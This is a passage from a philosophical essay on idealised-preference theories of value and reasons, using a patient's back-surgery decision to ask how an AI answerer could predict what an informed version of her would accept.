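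Jurjako compares reasons with colours. On an influential reading of the science of vision, for grass to be green is for it to look green to ordinary perceivers in normal light, although most of us think of greenness as something in the grass itself. Someone looking at the grass under a red lamp can still get its colour wrong, because the light isn't normal. Jurjako suggests that we could revise our idea of reasons in the same way, with "rational" in place of "in normal light".

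His critics think this revision would have more serious drawbacks than a similar one for colour. Tanyi, in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, points out that scientists can fairly easily specify normal conditions for seeing, whereas philosophers dispute what rationality is. He also thinks people are much less attached to intrinsic colours than to reasons with an authority of their own, and that taking away this authority might eliminate reasons altogether. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, asks why we would keep the concept of a moral reason after the revision. Perhaps we have it because we want to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone cares about. Jurjako responds that there would still be standards of rationality that people can meet or fail to meet, and he has a hunch that moral practice would survive the discovery.

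He also questions whether any revision is necessary. In several surveys, people with no training in philosophy read about two parties who disagree over a moral issue and say whether both could be right. Some of their answers suggest that they do not think of morality as independent of people's minds. Sun doubts that the answers show this, because a participant who says that both could be right may only mean that the action is acceptable in some situations and unacceptable in others. Participants are also readier to say that someone must be mistaken when the action is seriously wrong, such as selling children, but the seriousness of a wrong is not evidence about whether its wrongness depends on us. Jurjako can accept these doubts, because Enoch had claimed that ordinary talk about reasons assumes independent facts, and surveys that favor neither view do not support that claim.

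Jurjako's more general reply is that we idealise to allow for error. Any account of reasons has to accept that something can seem to be a reason without being one, and comparing a person's present view with her rational view allows for that. The reply explains why the ideal judge should differ from the actual one, but not why she should differ by having more information. Comparing Ana with an Ana who had slept badly for a month would also allow for error. Sobel's argument explains why information in particular improves her verdict, so the two replies are stronger together.

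Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, proposes doing without the ideal judge. The argument uses an example from Williams in which someone who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass that contains petrol. As Jurjako reports the argument, the drinker's actual desire for gin and the fact that petrol will not satisfy it are enough to explain why he should put the glass down. Jurjako thinks this is still idealisation, because it amounts to asking what a better-informed self would advise. But Reitsma's view suggests that an answerer could often help Ana by telling her how to get what she already wants, without imagining a changed Ana. This works less well if learning what lasting nerve damage is like would change how much she minds it.

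### When evidence may overrule the verdict

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have overlooked how differently idealisation can function in a subjectivist theory. This matters for someone answering Ana's question, because information affects her verdict in two ways. It corrects her beliefs about what the operation is likely to do, and it lets her judge an accurate picture of the operation in light of her concerns.

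Suppose first that the question is purely factual, and that the scans and records favour a worn disc over the childhood fall as the cause of Ana's pain by odds of 20 to 1. The answerer predicts that an informed Ana would blame the fall, and it knows that people in her position are right about such things four times out of five. If her mistakes are independent of any mistakes in the records, her verdict reduces the odds to 5 to 1. If she reached her verdict from the same records, it should count for less. On the tracking reading, her verdict is evidence, but the answerer should still say that the disc is the more likely cause. On the constituting reading, the records would matter only as evidence of what she would accept, and the answerer would have to say that the fall caused the pain.

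Ana's original question, whether to have the operation, mixes the two kinds. Suppose that an informed Ana has the evidence but doesn't know how her own operation would turn out. She scores the outcomes as before (1 for relief, 0 for no change and −3 for lasting damage), and the chances of relief and damage based on the records are still 60% and 40%. But she would insist that they are 80% and 20%, because her sister had the same operation and now runs marathons. With her figures, the operation has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so she would accept the advice to have it. With the figures from the records, the score is still −0.6.

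An answerer that took her overall verdict to constitute the right answer would recommend the operation. One that instead used the tracking reading for the probabilities and the constituting reading for the scores would replace her 80% with 60%, keep her −3 and advise against the operation. This second policy overrules the verdict she would reach, but it does so by applying her own concerns to the best available estimate of the risk. It seems clearly better, so an answerer should not treat "what would she accept?" as a single question when the answer depends on both facts and values.

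On the constituting reading, evidence could not overrule Ana's −3. It could only show that the answerer had predicted her score wrongly, perhaps by imagining an Ana who had no accurate idea of what living with the damage is like. But if there are independent facts about what is good for Ana, including how much the damage would matter to her life, an answerer that considered itself the better judge could set aside her −3 just as it set aside her 80%. Believers in such facts can reply that each person is usually the best judge of her own good. That reply depends on how reliable she is compared with the alternatives, so it protects her less as the answerer improves.

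The two readings also give developers different ways to choose an idealisation. If reflection tracks the right answer, they can test several kinds of judge on questions with known answers and keep the kind that is right most often. Wen and colleagues could measure how often hurried judges went wrong because each program either passed its tests or failed them. If reflection constitutes the right answer, developers have no independent answer to measure a judge against. Changing the idealisation then changes which answer is right, so a judge with a perfect record on factual questions may still be the wrong one to decide whether the operation is worth it to Ana. Developers would have to defend their choice by argument, as Sobel does for information, or ask Ana which improvements to her own judgement she would trust.

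## Who is the fully informed asker?

Sobel's argument supports giving Ana information but doesn't settle how much. Philosophers who think a person's informed desires determine what is good for her have often required her to know everything relevant. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that one thing is better for someone than another if she prefers it when fully acquainted with both.

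*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how the requirement grew by steps that each seem reasonable. A man may want a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects, so we ask what he would want if he knew them. To choose well, he should also know about the alternatives and be able to understand what he learns. He can learn some things only by experience, such as how each of two films would affect him. After a few more such steps, the informed version of him knows about every life open to him, has lived all of them, and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. Nobody like this exists, and several philosophers have argued that nobody could.

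### Lives that one person cannot compare

David Sobel, who later defended idealisation against Enoch, argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is "unworkable". One reason is that what a life is like depends on who is living it, so a judge comparing two very different lives would have to occupy both points of view. But as Shemmer summarises the objection, experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. Connie Rosati also made this objection.

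If the judge lived the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. A woman who has spent thirty years in a large city can't then discover what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she could experience them all as their owners would, but her verdicts might conflict. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage if he marries, and will then prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will prefer to be married. Restoring all the judge's memories at the end would not help much, because she would still have to weigh them from some point of view, and each life would have given her a different one.

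In Rosati's version of the objection, as Norlin (1995) describes it in a review of her paper, choosing a life differs from choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's taste for peach. But someone who decides whether to be alert to other people's feelings or stubbornly oblivious to them is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A person can fully appreciate either life only if she has the character that goes with it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

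Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means knowing everything about one's options. If it means knowing everything the person herself can know, Rosati might even accept the account.

A comparison can also be useful without being perfect. Ana remembers life before her back pain well enough to know that she preferred it. If her informed preference is what *makes* one life better for her, any distortion in her memory is a flaw in the standard itself, but an answerer that only needs a good estimate can tolerate some distortion. The objection is also weaker for some parts of her decision than for others. Four months of recovery probably won't make Ana a different sort of person, but twenty years of nerve damage might, and then the Ana who judged that life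 from the inside could have quite different concerns.

### Is she still Ana?

Rosati's other objection is that even if the informed person could exist, it is unclear why anyone should listen to her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, theories of this kind rest on the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be "completely alien" to her own. But becoming informed may change a person's goals. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy that she lacks to understand how much this hurts them, and with that empathy would want her to stop. The actual woman may be unmoved by this. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want her to.

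Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, even when they conflict with the rest. If the blunt woman would like to be kind, her empathetic self represents a wish she already has. In a passage Shemmer quotes, Rosati herself similarly allows that an informed self can have authority for us, provided it still addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed view. Ana wants such a view because she hopes to walk without pain and is afraid of making her back worse. An informed Ana who still cares about these things can speak for her, even if she has changed in other ways.

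This condition is much harder to check when the change is enormous. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines that acquiring full information has turned him into a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows Carlsmith an ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines computing something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake.

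Carlsmith can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or just become an alien. He asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog called Fido should consult a galaxy-brained former Fido. That seems absurd, and it isn't obvious why humans should be different.

Approving of a change afterwards can't show that it was an improvement. Carlsmith would agree with Galaxy Joe if he underwent the same changes, but he would also agree with the results of many bad changes. In another of his examples, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although the book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. After reading it, he would think it had opened his eyes. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could say the same.

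If there are independent facts about value, Galaxy Joe may still be an excellent witness to them. But Carlsmith would need a reason to trust him, such as a record of good advice on matters they both understand. On the constituting reading, even such a record would not help.

### The same facts, told differently

David Velleman raised another difficulty in a 1988 paper on Brandt's theory. Brandt asked people to bring the relevant facts vividly to mind, but there are many ways to represent a fact, and they can affect people differently. Suppose again that four patients in ten suffer lasting damage from Ana's operation. She might think of this as a percentage, as a diagram of a damaged nerve, or as her neighbour's account of a year spent mostly in bed. Requiring the informed Ana to know all the facts doesn't determine which of these she has in mind when she decides.

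Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't solve the problem. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Denny knows he could save several lives, on average, by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. But presumably he could also imagine the piano more vividly. Carlsmith asks why vivid imagination should be required at all, and why we should trust a person's judgment when they are calm over their judgment when they are emotional.

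Sobel's later defence of idealisation offers a partial answer. If the purpose of information is to show Ana what her options would be like, a representation is bad to the extent that it gives her a false impression. Her neighbour's story may accurately convey what a bad outcome is like, though it makes that outcome seem almost certain. A percentage corrects this but doesn't convey what living with the outcome would be like, so she needs both. However, two equally accurate sets of representations could still leave her with different preferences. In that case, there is no fact about what the informed Ana would accept until someone specifies how she learned what she knows.

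### When information removes the question

Now suppose that Ana asks, "What am I failing to understand about this operation?" She still thinks recovery takes a week, when it takes four months. An informed Ana would know everything about the operation, including the recovery time. If she asked the same question, the correct answer would be "nothing", and she would accept it. Under the original schema, the answerer should therefore say "nothing" to the actual Ana, which is false and would leave her mistaken about the recovery time.

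Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, following a 1978 paper by Robert Shope. Someone commits it by explaining how things are in terms of what would happen under some condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing being explained. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses the man from Williams's example who is about to drink petrol, believing it to be gin. He has a good reason to find out what is in the glass, but his fully informed self already knows and so has no wish to find out. Similarly, an informed Ana would see no point in getting a second opinion, though the actual Ana might badly need one.

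Alvin Plantinga found a related problem in theories of truth in 1982. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, reconstruct his argument. Its target is any theory like Putnam's, on which a statement is true if and only if people would believe it in ideal conditions. Apply such a theory to the statement "conditions are ideal":

1. If conditions were ideal, the statement would be true.
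2. By the theory, people in those ideal conditions would therefore believe it.
3. But according to the theory, a statement is true *now* if people would believe it in ideal conditions.
4. So conditions are ideal now.

This conclusion is plainly false. The theory is also supposed to hold necessarily, so it implies that conditions could never have been less than ideal. Plantinga concluded that only someone who believes in God could sensibly accept the theory.

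Brogaard and Salerno consider a version with different ideal conditions for each statement. The best conditions for judging what damaged Ana's back need not be the best ones for judging whether those conditions hold. This blocks Plantinga's argument as he gave it, but they found that the problem remains for the statement "conditions are ideal for finding out whether some statement is true". Any conditions that were ideal for judging this statement would make it true. By the same reasoning as before, the statement must then be true in every possible world, so a world without anyone capable of finding things out would be impossible.

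This is a serious problem for a definition of truth. An answerer might be able to ignore one peculiar statement, but Ana's question is ordinary. Making the ideal conditions specific to her question doesn't help, because the facts relevant to what she is failing to understand are exactly the ones she doesn't know. Even if she learned only those facts, she would answer "nothing".

### Asking for advice

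The repair is to have the informed Ana advise the actual one. Railton's A+ already does this, since the test is what he would want A to want in A's position. According to *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Sobel thought that wording like Railton's avoids the trouble. For answers, the revised schema is:

*An answer a to a question q is good for an asker h if I(h), considering h as she actually is, would advise h to accept a.*

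The informed Ana compares what she knows with what the actual Ana believes, and would advise her to accept "recovery takes four months, not a week". To do this, she has to know about Ana as well as the operation. She also has to choose which gaps in Ana's knowledge matter, since the actual Ana doesn't know the names of the surgical instruments either. And she has to consider Ana as she is when she asks, because once Ana understands the reply, it no longer describes something she has missed.

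*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) explains the difference between the two kinds of test with an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. On the *example* model, we ask what a fully rational version of her would want to do, which is presumably to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player got that close, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent. On the *advice* model, we ask what the rational version would want the actual player to do, which is to leave the court and calm down.

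Ana may have weaknesses of her own. Suppose that the operation usually succeeds only if patients exercise every day for four months, and that she has never kept up an exercise programme for more than two weeks. A perfectly disciplined Ana would have the operation and do the exercises, but she might advise the actual Ana not to book the operation until she has found someone to supervise the exercises.

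An adviser can't hold everything about the actual person fixed, or she would have to go along with the wish to drink from the glass of petrol. Tubert proposes that she hold fixed only what the person is capable of and any desires that don't rest on other desires. Someone may want to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. If it doesn't, the adviser can disregard her wish to catch the bus, but not her wish to go to the beach. Under this rule, the informed Ana could disregard a wish for surgery that rests on a false belief about recovery, but would have to respect the underlying wish to walk without pain.

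The repair works only if the adviser considers the actual person without changing her first. Hyun shows this with two objections to Kate Manne's theory that someone has a reason to act only if she would be motivated to do so after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Manne can deal with the man and his petrol by making the conversation very short. The adviser asks whether he would like to know what is really in the glass, he says yes, and the adviser recommends finding out. But Ms. Introvert is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend, yet even a brief conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would not want to call anyone. Mrs. Prideful is hungry, but meeting someone far more rational than herself would depress her so much that she would no longer want to eat.

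These characters are far-fetched, but an answerer could easily make a similar mistake about Ana. Suppose she asks whether she should talk to someone about her fear of surgery. If the answerer predicts what she would accept after a long, patient conversation, it may find that she would no longer be afraid and would see no need to talk to anyone, but the actual Ana has not had that conversation.

### An adviser who does not wish her well

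The advice model doesn't guarantee that the adviser will be kind. An informed Ana who had lived a thousand richer lives might look back at the actual Ana with contempt, and advise her accordingly. Shemmer compares the adviser to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The man's wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for his neighbour. Similarly, if a person's informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for his actual self.

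Shemmer objects to requiring that the adviser be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to explain. He offers a weaker requirement, that the adviser give only advice that the actual person could, in principle, reasonably accept. She doesn't have to understand the justification herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could. Shemmer argues that the adviser must then rely on the goals the person has, or has reason to have, and on information that others could in principle check.

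This rules out some advice that seems good. In one of Shemmer's cases, a man wants to see a good action film and goes to the latest Bond film, which is a good one. He hates it and wishes he had seen a subtle drama instead. His informed self knows that he would have loved the drama, but Shemmer thinks that nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have justified the advice to see it. In a more troubling case, a man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, has come to respect gay people, and thinks that the actual man would be much happier without his prejudices. The actual man could only conclude that his informed self had been bewitched. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or some of our intuitions about well-being.

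An answerer has more freedom here than a philosopher who wants to define well-being. It could tell the film-goer that most people with his tastes disliked the Bond film, and rely on his wish to enjoy the evening. Shemmer objects that using that wish brings the idea of pleasure into the definition, but this doesn't matter to someone who is only recommending a film. Developers could also require a benevolent adviser and rely on the ordinary understanding of what it is to wish someone well. But then the standard would depend partly on an idea of Ana's good that doesn't come from what she would accept, and the developers would have to say where it does come from.

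### A more modest asker

Most of these objections are strongest when the informed asker is very different from the actual one. One way to keep the two similar is to give the informed asker only the facts relevant to the question. Ana would learn how often the operation helps people in her condition, how long they take to recover, what physiotherapy could achieve without surgery, and what people with nerve damage can and can't do. She wouldn't need to know what it is like to be a nun or a mountaineer.

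Sobel's argument suggests that a fact is relevant if it makes Ana's picture of her options more accurate. Counting every fact that would change her verdict would be too broad, because almost anything might change it, including the novel that turns altruists into egoists. The length of recovery passes the narrower test, but the novel's general outlook on life doesn't. What nerve damage feels like also passes, although learning it might change how much she minds the prospect.

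Another way is to make only those changes that the actual asker would recognise as corrections. The answerer, or whoever designs it, could describe a change to Ana without telling her which answer it would favour, and ask whether she would trust her judgement more afterwards. She would probably say yes to a good night's sleep, accurate figures and a talk with two former patients. She might say no to a drug that removed all fear of surgery, because she thinks some of her fear is reasonable. If she knew which answer each change would favour, she could approve only the changes that supported what she already wanted to do.

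Carlsmith trusts a modest version of himself more than Galaxy Joe. He sometimes imagines a "ghost" with unlimited patience that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions mean for other people. It is not much cleverer than he is, and it can't understand anything he couldn't. He says this makes him feel he knows what he is dealing with.

The obvious drawback is that people may refuse corrections they need. Shemmer's bigot would not regard two weeks on the island as an improvement to his judgement. Separating facts from values again helps. The answerer can use the best evidence on the facts without anyone's permission, but the asker's consent matters for changes to her values. This still protects any part of the bigot's hatred that doesn't depend on false beliefs, and any rule that lets people keep their own values will protect some bad ones.

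Ana may also change her mind about what counts as a correction. She might trust her calm judgement most on a calm morning, but think on a bad night that only someone in pain can judge what relief is worth. Asking her which improvements she would trust then gives no clear answer.

Modesty also doesn't settle where to stop. Carlsmith imagines letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. He points out that this is a problem for a process that is supposed to *define* what is valuable, and that it is easier to find a process he would trust more than his present self. An answerer that only needs better guidance than Ana's first reaction can therefore stop at an informed Ana who has had a week to think, even though a second week might improve her judgement slightly.

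A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests proceeding in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Ana might approve of learning the medical facts, and the Ana who knew them might approve of a month's reflection. But if only the latest Ana has to approve each step, a long enough series could produce someone as strange as Galaxy Joe, whom the first Ana would never have trusted. If the first Ana has to approve every step, the process must stop when she can no longer understand what it would do to her. She would probably have learned what she needs for a decision about back surgery well before then.

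## Would different ways of reflecting reach the same verdict?

Suppose developers settle on a modest informed asker, so Ana gets the surgical records, conversations with two former patients and a week to think. She might talk first to the patient who is hiking again or to the one who has lost the feeling in her left foot, and she might think alone or debate the decision with her sister. It wouldn't matter which of these ways of reflecting the answerer predicted if they all led to the same verdict, but if they didn't, there would be no single answer that Ana would accept on reflection, even with Ana and the facts held fixed.

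### The order of the arguments

A verdict is path-dependent if it depends on the order or manner in which someone encountered the information and arguments. For factual beliefs, path dependence is a mistake. Suppose Ana starts at even odds that a worn disc is causing her pain. A scan multiplies the odds by four, and a separate test halves them. She should end at 2 to 1 whichever result arrives first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. But no similar rule determines how much a story about a numb foot should change her fear of numbness, and the first story she hears may affect what she notices in the second.

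Readers of Yudkowsky's work on extrapolated volition objected that accidents of this kind could decide the result of the extrapolation. A person's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she comes to trust it, and the arguments she already trusts affect how she hears the next one. In an example from Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, and you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you would have ended up with other values, and it is hard to say which set would have been the mistake. Carlsmith thinks the same could happen to idealised people, even if they all eventually read the same books.

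Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this in 2004. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can compute whether they will. He used "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. One unsettled question can create a lot of spread, because someone who doesn't know what kind of person to become will be unsure about countless smaller choices. Reflection can also reduce spread. For example, a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

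Yudkowsky proposed that an AI facing too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. This keeps the AI from acting on a result that depends on a passing mood, but it is useful only if different ways of reflecting still agree on enough questions.

### Insight or mind-hacking

Some paths of reflection seem plainly illegitimate, and excluding them would remove some of the disagreement, but it is hard to say which they are. Carlsmith ends up grateful for the insight if his reflection includes the novel that turns altruists into egoists, and relieved to have escaped brainwashing if it doesn't. When a fiery orator convinces a crowd that two plus two is five, we can check the arithmetic, but on the constituting reading there is nothing comparable to check the novel against.

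Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If the orator could just as easily have convinced the crowd of the opposite, his success doesn't count in favor of his view. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also fails to flag the novel, which may persuade people only because of its content. In another of his cases, people who use a bliss machine come to regard time in it as the highest good, because it gives their brains strong reward signals of the same kind that travel, good food and love do. They may be addicted, or they may have learned how good the experience is.

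The test would still flag some things that could influence Ana during her week. Suppose a hospital's video makes almost everyone who watches it want surgery, and the same music and editing could make them want to refuse it. She should probably discount the video's effect on her. But the test doesn't help with a former patient who tells the truth and happens to be unusually likeable.

### Three ways to choose a procedure

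A developer could choose Ana's procedure for reflecting based on her actual attitudes, based on the attitudes she would have after reflection, or without considering her attitudes at all. Carlsmith finds problems with all three options.

The natural choice that ignores her attitudes is to give her all the relevant information. This works well for Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. It does little for Giovanni, who believes that he may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he could know every fact about suits and children without learning which. Developers might have him reason by the standards that work in science, such as a preference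 for simple theories. But if simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, that reason doesn't carry over to a subject with no independent truth. (On the tracking reading, it might.)

Letting Ana's actual attitudes decide how she should reflect seems more respectful, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about surgery. Telling her to use the procedure she prefers would then be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by using the best rule. This approach also gives her views about procedure an authority that her other desires lack. Carlsmith's Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but it isn't obvious why a desire should win because it is about another desire. The approach also leaves Ana no way to be wrong about procedure. If she preferred to lock in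 her beliefs before hearing the evidence, that would be the right method by definition.

Asking which procedure Ana would choose if she were better informed and more thoughtful doesn't settle the matter, because a developer would already need a procedure to work out what she would choose. Requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure would endorse having gone through it is far too weak, since even brainwashing can produce someone who is glad of it. Christiano's fixed-point condition, J = R(J), has the same weakness.

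So developers can't avoid making a value judgement when they choose a procedure. How much this matters depends on how often sensible procedures disagree.

### Preferences formed in answering

Ana can't go through the same week again in a different order with no memory of the first time, so the available evidence comes from comparing similar people, including in studies of organised deliberation, and from asking one person the same thing in different ways. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe several experiments in which how the question was asked seems to have helped create the preference.

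In one experiment, published by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which of the same sums they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

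The participants responded quickly and might have agreed after thinking it over, but it is unclear what they would have agreed on. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to double its value, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais is more telling, because people have reflected on it at length. The statistician Leonard Savage presented it as a lottery with a hundred tickets, in which a person chooses between gambles 1 and 2 and then, separately, between gambles 3 and 4.

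| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too at first, although this violated his own theory of rational choice. In the table, the last row is the same for both gambles in each pair, and without it the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that a consistent person would choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, and his theory permits both.

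Others were less sure that the common pattern is a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. So even people's views about what counts as an error can depend on which argument they just heard.

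This doesn't mean that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product at different prices. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and it seems safe to call that a mistake. Ana's wish to walk without pain is surely as stable as those customers' wish for lower bills. Her score of −3 for lasting nerve damage is more like the price of the mug. She has never lived with such damage or had to weigh it against anything, and she may arrive at a number only because someone asks for one.

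### The rational person inside

Many economists respond to such findings by trying to recover the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made the approach popular, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is very close to the idea of an informed asker.

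Infante and colleagues think that behavioral welfare economics assumes an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences are merely interfered with by human psychology. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Infante and colleagues ask whether one customer, Joe, really prefers cake or fruit. To find out, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But perhaps nothing in this information determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. He would then feel drawn, like Joe, to whichever is at the front of the counter, and would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking it.

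If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options the same way however they are displayed, SuperReasoner could comply by inventing a ranking. The cafeteria's manager would learn nothing from it about what Joe wanted all along.

Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with System 2, Daniel Kahneman's name for the slow, reflective half of the mind. On Kahneman's own account, System 2 evolved later than the faster System 1 and mostly helps when System 1 gets into difficulty. There is no reason to expect System 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

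Hausman answered that purification needs no inner agent. A woman who cares about her health, binges on sugar and regrets it every time would clearly skip the binges if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016), his critics acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. His example is convincing, but it is an easy case because her concern, her knowledge and her regret all count against the binges. Another possible defence is to define purified preferences as those she would have if they were consistent. That also avoids the inner agent, but Savage's table shows that there can be more than one way to become consistent.

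Reflection may therefore still be useful, but the critique shows that removing Ana's errors may leave some of her questions without an answer, and that an answerer which always reports what she "really" wants will sometimes have to invent it.

### Separating values from mistakes

Removing errors also requires knowing which parts of Ana's behaviour are errors. Economists have proposed a method that doctors could use to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient based on her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The method estimates how much she exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities, then recalculates her choice without these effects.

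This could reverse the advice to Ana. With her score of −3 for lasting damage, the operation had an expected score of −0.6. Suppose an analyst finds that she generally gives losses three times the weight of equal gains, and treats this as a bias. He would correct the −3 to −1, and the expected score would become 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another analyst might say that minding losses more than she enjoys gains, as many people do, is one of her values. Both would predict the same behaviour from her.

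Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. They split the policy into a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair fits if p(R) = π. For any policy and any values, some planner fits, because a planner can produce π regardless of the values. An AI could therefore predict everything Ana will do without learning anything about what she wants.

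Scientists usually deal with an excess of theories by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines of code are enough to build them from π:

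- Ana has no values at all, and her planner just outputs π.
- Ana is perfectly rational, and what she values is doing whatever she does.
- Ana is perfectly irrational. She hates whatever she does and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

We can't even use simplicity to tell a sensible account from its opposite. If we reverse all of Ana's values and reverse her planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, her behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer.

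A sensible account is probably more complex than these, because it has to include the size of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of their values and biases would have to quantify that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen account is short.

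Asking Ana doesn't avoid the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says "I'm probably too scared of nerve damage", the answerer has to assume something about how well she judges her own fears. Yet people routinely attribute values and mistakes to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. A developer can build in such assumptions too, such as the uncontroversial one that someone who snatches her hand from a hot stove would rather not be burned. But it is controversial whether to treat Ana's extra weight on losses as a bias, and developers who disagree about it will predict different informed Anas from the same data.

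### Living with more than one verdict

One reply is that Ana should aim for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit. Ana might believe that nobody should risk lasting harm for the sake of comfort, but also be glad that she once had a risky knee operation. She then has to revise one of these views. This method describes careful thinking well, and it lets her question how she reflects. If a way of reflecting would make her give up something she cherishes, she can count that as a reason against reflecting that way. But the method doesn't guarantee a single result, because Ana could reach a stable view either by keeping her principle and regretting the operation or by dropping the principle and staying glad.

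Another reply, roughly Carlsmith's, is to let Ana choose. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may reject that self, and that what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, Ana's choice partly *creates* her values, so before she chooses there may be nothing for an answerer to predict. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary, but his view at least leaves an open decision about Ana's back to Ana.

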